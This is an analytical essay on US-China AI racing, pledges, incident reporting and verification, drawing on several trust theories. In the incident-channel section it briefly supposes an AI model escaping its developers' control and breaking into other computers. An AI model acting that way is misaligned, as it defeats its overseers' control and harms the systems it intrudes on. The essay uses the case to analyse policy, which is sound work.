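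Katzke and Futerman begin with two assumptions that supporters of a race often make: that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. If both are true, a state that is about to lose the race has reason to attack before its rival wins. Racing also makes it more likely that developers lose control of their systems. Even a successful American project could damage democracy at home, because it would give so much power to so few people. They conclude that the assumptions used to justify a race are reasons to avoid one.

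The earlier calculation, which valued losing control of AI at −10 for an expansionist state, shows how much their conclusion depends on the size of the danger. The table assumes that this disaster could follow if either side races, and that it would harm both. It shows how confident an expansionist state must be that its rival will hold back before holding back itself.

| Chance of disaster if anyone races | Confidence needed |
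|---|---|
| 5% | It races whatever it expects |
| 10% | 82% |
| 20% | 36% |
| 30% | 21% |

If the danger from racing is between about 8 and 10 per cent, the race is a trust dilemma in which each side would hold back only if it were nearly certain that the other would too. Above 20 per cent, both could hold back even if they were fairly suspicious of each other. But the two governments must hold similar views of the danger. If American officials put it at 30 per cent and Chinese officials at 2 per cent, China will race, and the Americans will race too if they know this.

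The opposing view is that the race is a contest for advantage. Trump said on 20 November that "whoever wins SI [super intelligence] wins", and Bessent said the same day that the United States "must stay ahead". Frudd (2026) reports both remarks in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. A government that believes this and sees little danger is in the first row of the table. It would race even if it knew its rival had stopped, so reassurance would be pointless.

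While the result is in doubt, a government that races out of fear behaves much like one that races to win. The two should differ once they have a comfortable lead. A frightened government could slow down a little and use part of its lead to work on safety, while an ambitious one would press on. Trump has cited the American lead as a reason not to slow down, which favours the contest view. Xi's calls for human control are harder to interpret, because a country that is behind gains from slowing the leader whether or not it fears the technology.

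### Cheap pledges and costly reports

Kydd's theory predicts that the Shenzhen understanding will change neither government's opinion of the other. Almost any government, even one that planned to automate military decisions, would say that humans should make them. Suppose American officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that China is a security seeker. If a security seeker would make this pledge 95 per cent of the time and an expansionist 90 per cent, the pledge should raise their estimate only to 31 per cent.

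Military plans on both sides give further reason for doubt. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has announced a new command for autonomous warfare. Liao told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to decide faster than its enemies.

China made a more substantial gesture on 24 November, when it extended a pause in its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Factories need these materials to make chips and military equipment, so Beijing gave up an easy way to retaliate against the new American chip controls, though it can end the pause later. Xi also wants calm relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. An expansionist government might have extended the pause for the same reason.

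Kydd's theory also casts doubt on the common advice to start with relatively easy issues. George Chen, a consultant interviewed for The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, suggested beginning with one such as farm trade to show results and build mutual trust. Soybean sales may improve the mood, but both countries profit from them at once, so they reveal little about how either would behave when it could gain by cheating.

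The incident channel could provide better evidence. Suppose an AI model in a Chinese laboratory got out of its developers' control and broke into computers elsewhere in China. By reporting this, Beijing would reveal how capable the model was and where its own security had failed. Former American officials value AI talks partly for the insight they offer into China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. A report would be informative because this interest gives Beijing a reason to keep quiet. If a security seeker would report a hidden accident 60 per cent of the time and an expansionist 15 per cent, one report should raise American trust from 30 to 63 per cent.

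Washington would learn much less from silence, because it could not know whether there had been anything to report. A report of an accident that foreigners had already noticed would also be weak evidence.

Kydd's theory would gain support if a voluntary report of this kind led the other government to relax a restriction, such as its chip controls. It would lose support if either government made a large concession because of an unwritten pledge, or if several risky disclosures changed nothing.

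### Rules at home as evidence

McManus and her co-authors developed their model from cases such as Gorbachev's reforms, so applying it to AI is an inference. It suggests that a state could give a rival information about its intentions, at little risk to itself, by imposing rules on its own laboratories.

Suppose Beijing required every Chinese developer to show, before releasing a model, that the model could not help someone make a biological weapon. China would gain most of the protection whatever Washington did. But if testing delayed Chinese models, American companies could gain an advantage. A quick safety test would therefore carry less risk for China than a limit on training, though it would also be weaker evidence that China was willing to give something up.

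The link between rules at home and restraint abroad is uncertain here too. A government that fears losing control of AI at home may well want limits abroad. But Beijing also regulates AI to control what its citizens read, and stricter censorship is not useful evidence about its foreign policy. American officials would have to work out which motive is behind a given rule.

Beijing could observe American rules more easily than Washington could observe Chinese ones, because Congress debates its rules in public, while Chinese military regulations are often secret. In June, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human judgement and accountability as the armed forces adopt AI. Congress has not passed them. If it did, they would bind later presidents as well as Trump, so Beijing could learn more from them than from a remark in Shenzhen.

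Domestic rules also avoid one American objection to international ones. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has said dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A law on American laboratories would not require an international body. Trump's objection is economic. After Shenzhen he said he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but not rules that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

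The inference would look stronger if officials in one country cited the other's domestic rules, in private assessments, as grounds for a later agreement. It would fail if they saw those rules as a chance to get ahead. News Times' *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) reports that policymakers in both countries worry that safeguards at home would let the other side race ahead.

### Would either side refuse a good offer?

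On Larson's account, each government will reject terms because the other proposed them, even when those terms suit both. Some of their public aims already overlap. Before Shenzhen, Bessent said he wanted to exchange methods for testing advanced models and to keep human judgement "firmly in command", The Straits Times reported. Xi asked for AI to always remain under human control.

The readings described above could easily prevent a deal. American officials who share McGuire's view would suspect a trick if Beijing accepted their terms. Chinese officials who think Washington is negotiating from fear might hold out for a better offer.

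Despite these suspicions, the two governments agreed in September on a dialogue and an incident channel. That counts against a strong version of Larson's argument, though she does recommend small agreements.

Conflicting interests might explain a failure to agree just as well. Jamieson Greer, the American trade representative, called advanced chips the "crown jewels of American technology" and said they were not part of the September talks, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*. If Beijing will accept limits on AI only in return for chips, and Washington won't sell the chips whatever Beijing offers, there is no deal that both would accept. Trump has even claimed that neither side wants limits. Before the September summit he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position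 too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

A reversal like the American one of 1955 would be good evidence for Larson's account. For example, Washington might propose that each side report any AI attack on a power grid within 24 hours, then call the rule inadequate once Beijing accepted it. Historians would still have to check whether something else had changed, such as new intelligence about Chinese capabilities. Draft agreements showing that the two sides' minimum terms never overlapped would be evidence against her account.

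### A bond between two leaders

Trump and Xi have had the long meetings that Wheeler's theory requires. They spent nearly nine hours together in Beijing in May, according to a Chinese account that Tracking People's Daily translated in *The Deal Beijing Offered Trump*. In Shenzhen, Xi met Trump at the airport, breaking with decades of precedent, and hugged him. Trump called Xi a friend and said that "as long as you and I are in charge" there would never be a problem.

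Wheeler's account requires security dilemma sensibility as well as warmth, and Trump's remark that China wanted to stop American progress shows little of it. Xi had a practical reason to be friendly, because he needed to slow the growth of American chip controls. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero called Trump "Xi's best option" in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump also spoke of a very special bond with Kim Jong-un, but it produced no nuclear agreement.

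Wheeler's theory also implies that any such bond may not extend to officials, and events in November fit this. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The departments run by Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had helped to draft the latest curbs, and both men sat beside Trump in Shenzhen. But a president can stop his own departments, so if Trump knew about the restrictions and let them go ahead, the episode is evidence of a weak bond rather than a strong one that his officials ignored.

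China's Commerce Ministry said the restrictions violated understandings between the two leaders. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, was more forgiving, saying that American agencies had "different practices" and that Beijing was showing some patience. Wheeler would expect a trusting government to look for an innocent explanation like Zhou's, but it was also convenient for a government that was not ready to retaliate.

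Trump and Xi's personal relationship will probably not outlast Trump's presidency, which has two years left. Most observers expect Xi to win a fourth term in 2027, so he will soon have to deal with a president who was not at any of these meetings. If the incident channel deteriorated as soon as Trump left, that would support Wheeler's emphasis on the two leaders. If officials who had never met Xi kept using the channel, their own reasons for keeping it would have mattered more than the leaders' bond. For now, the best evidence would be private. Wheeler's case would be stronger if Trump had blocked a new chip control because he believed Xi was sincere, rather than to help Nvidia sell chips.

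### Is verified reliance enough?

A more modest position is that the two governments don't need to trust each other if each can check what the other does. Many American supporters of SALT took this view of the Soviet Union. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) takes a similar approach to China, predicting that future engagement will test commitments and limit risks without resolving the main conflicts.

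The figures for the AI race give this position some support, because a state can hold back whether its confidence in the other side comes from trust or from inspections. The inspections need not be very good if both governments are frightened enough of the technology. Suppose American officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that China would restrain itself without being watched. If they put the risk of disaster at 20 per cent, they need to be 36 per cent confident of China's restraint, so it would be enough for inspections to deter cheating in about one in five of the cases where China would otherwise cheat. If they put the risk at 10 per cent, inspections would have to deter cheating in 77 per cent of those cases.

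That calculation applies to limits on developing AI, for which checks are still immature. It does not help much with the Shenzhen understanding. A satellite cannot show whether an officer weighed a decision to attack or approved a computer's choice in two seconds, and even an inspector in the command post might not be able to tell. Liao worries that, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure will come to depend on the machine's recommendations.

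Each government could instead rely on the other's self-interest, since no leader wants software to start a war they did not choose. In peacetime that may be enough. But if Chinese systems could react in seconds, American commanders might feel they had to automate their own, and Chinese commanders would reason the same way. Both sides might prefer to keep humans in charge but automate anyway, because neither believed the other would wait for a human to decide.
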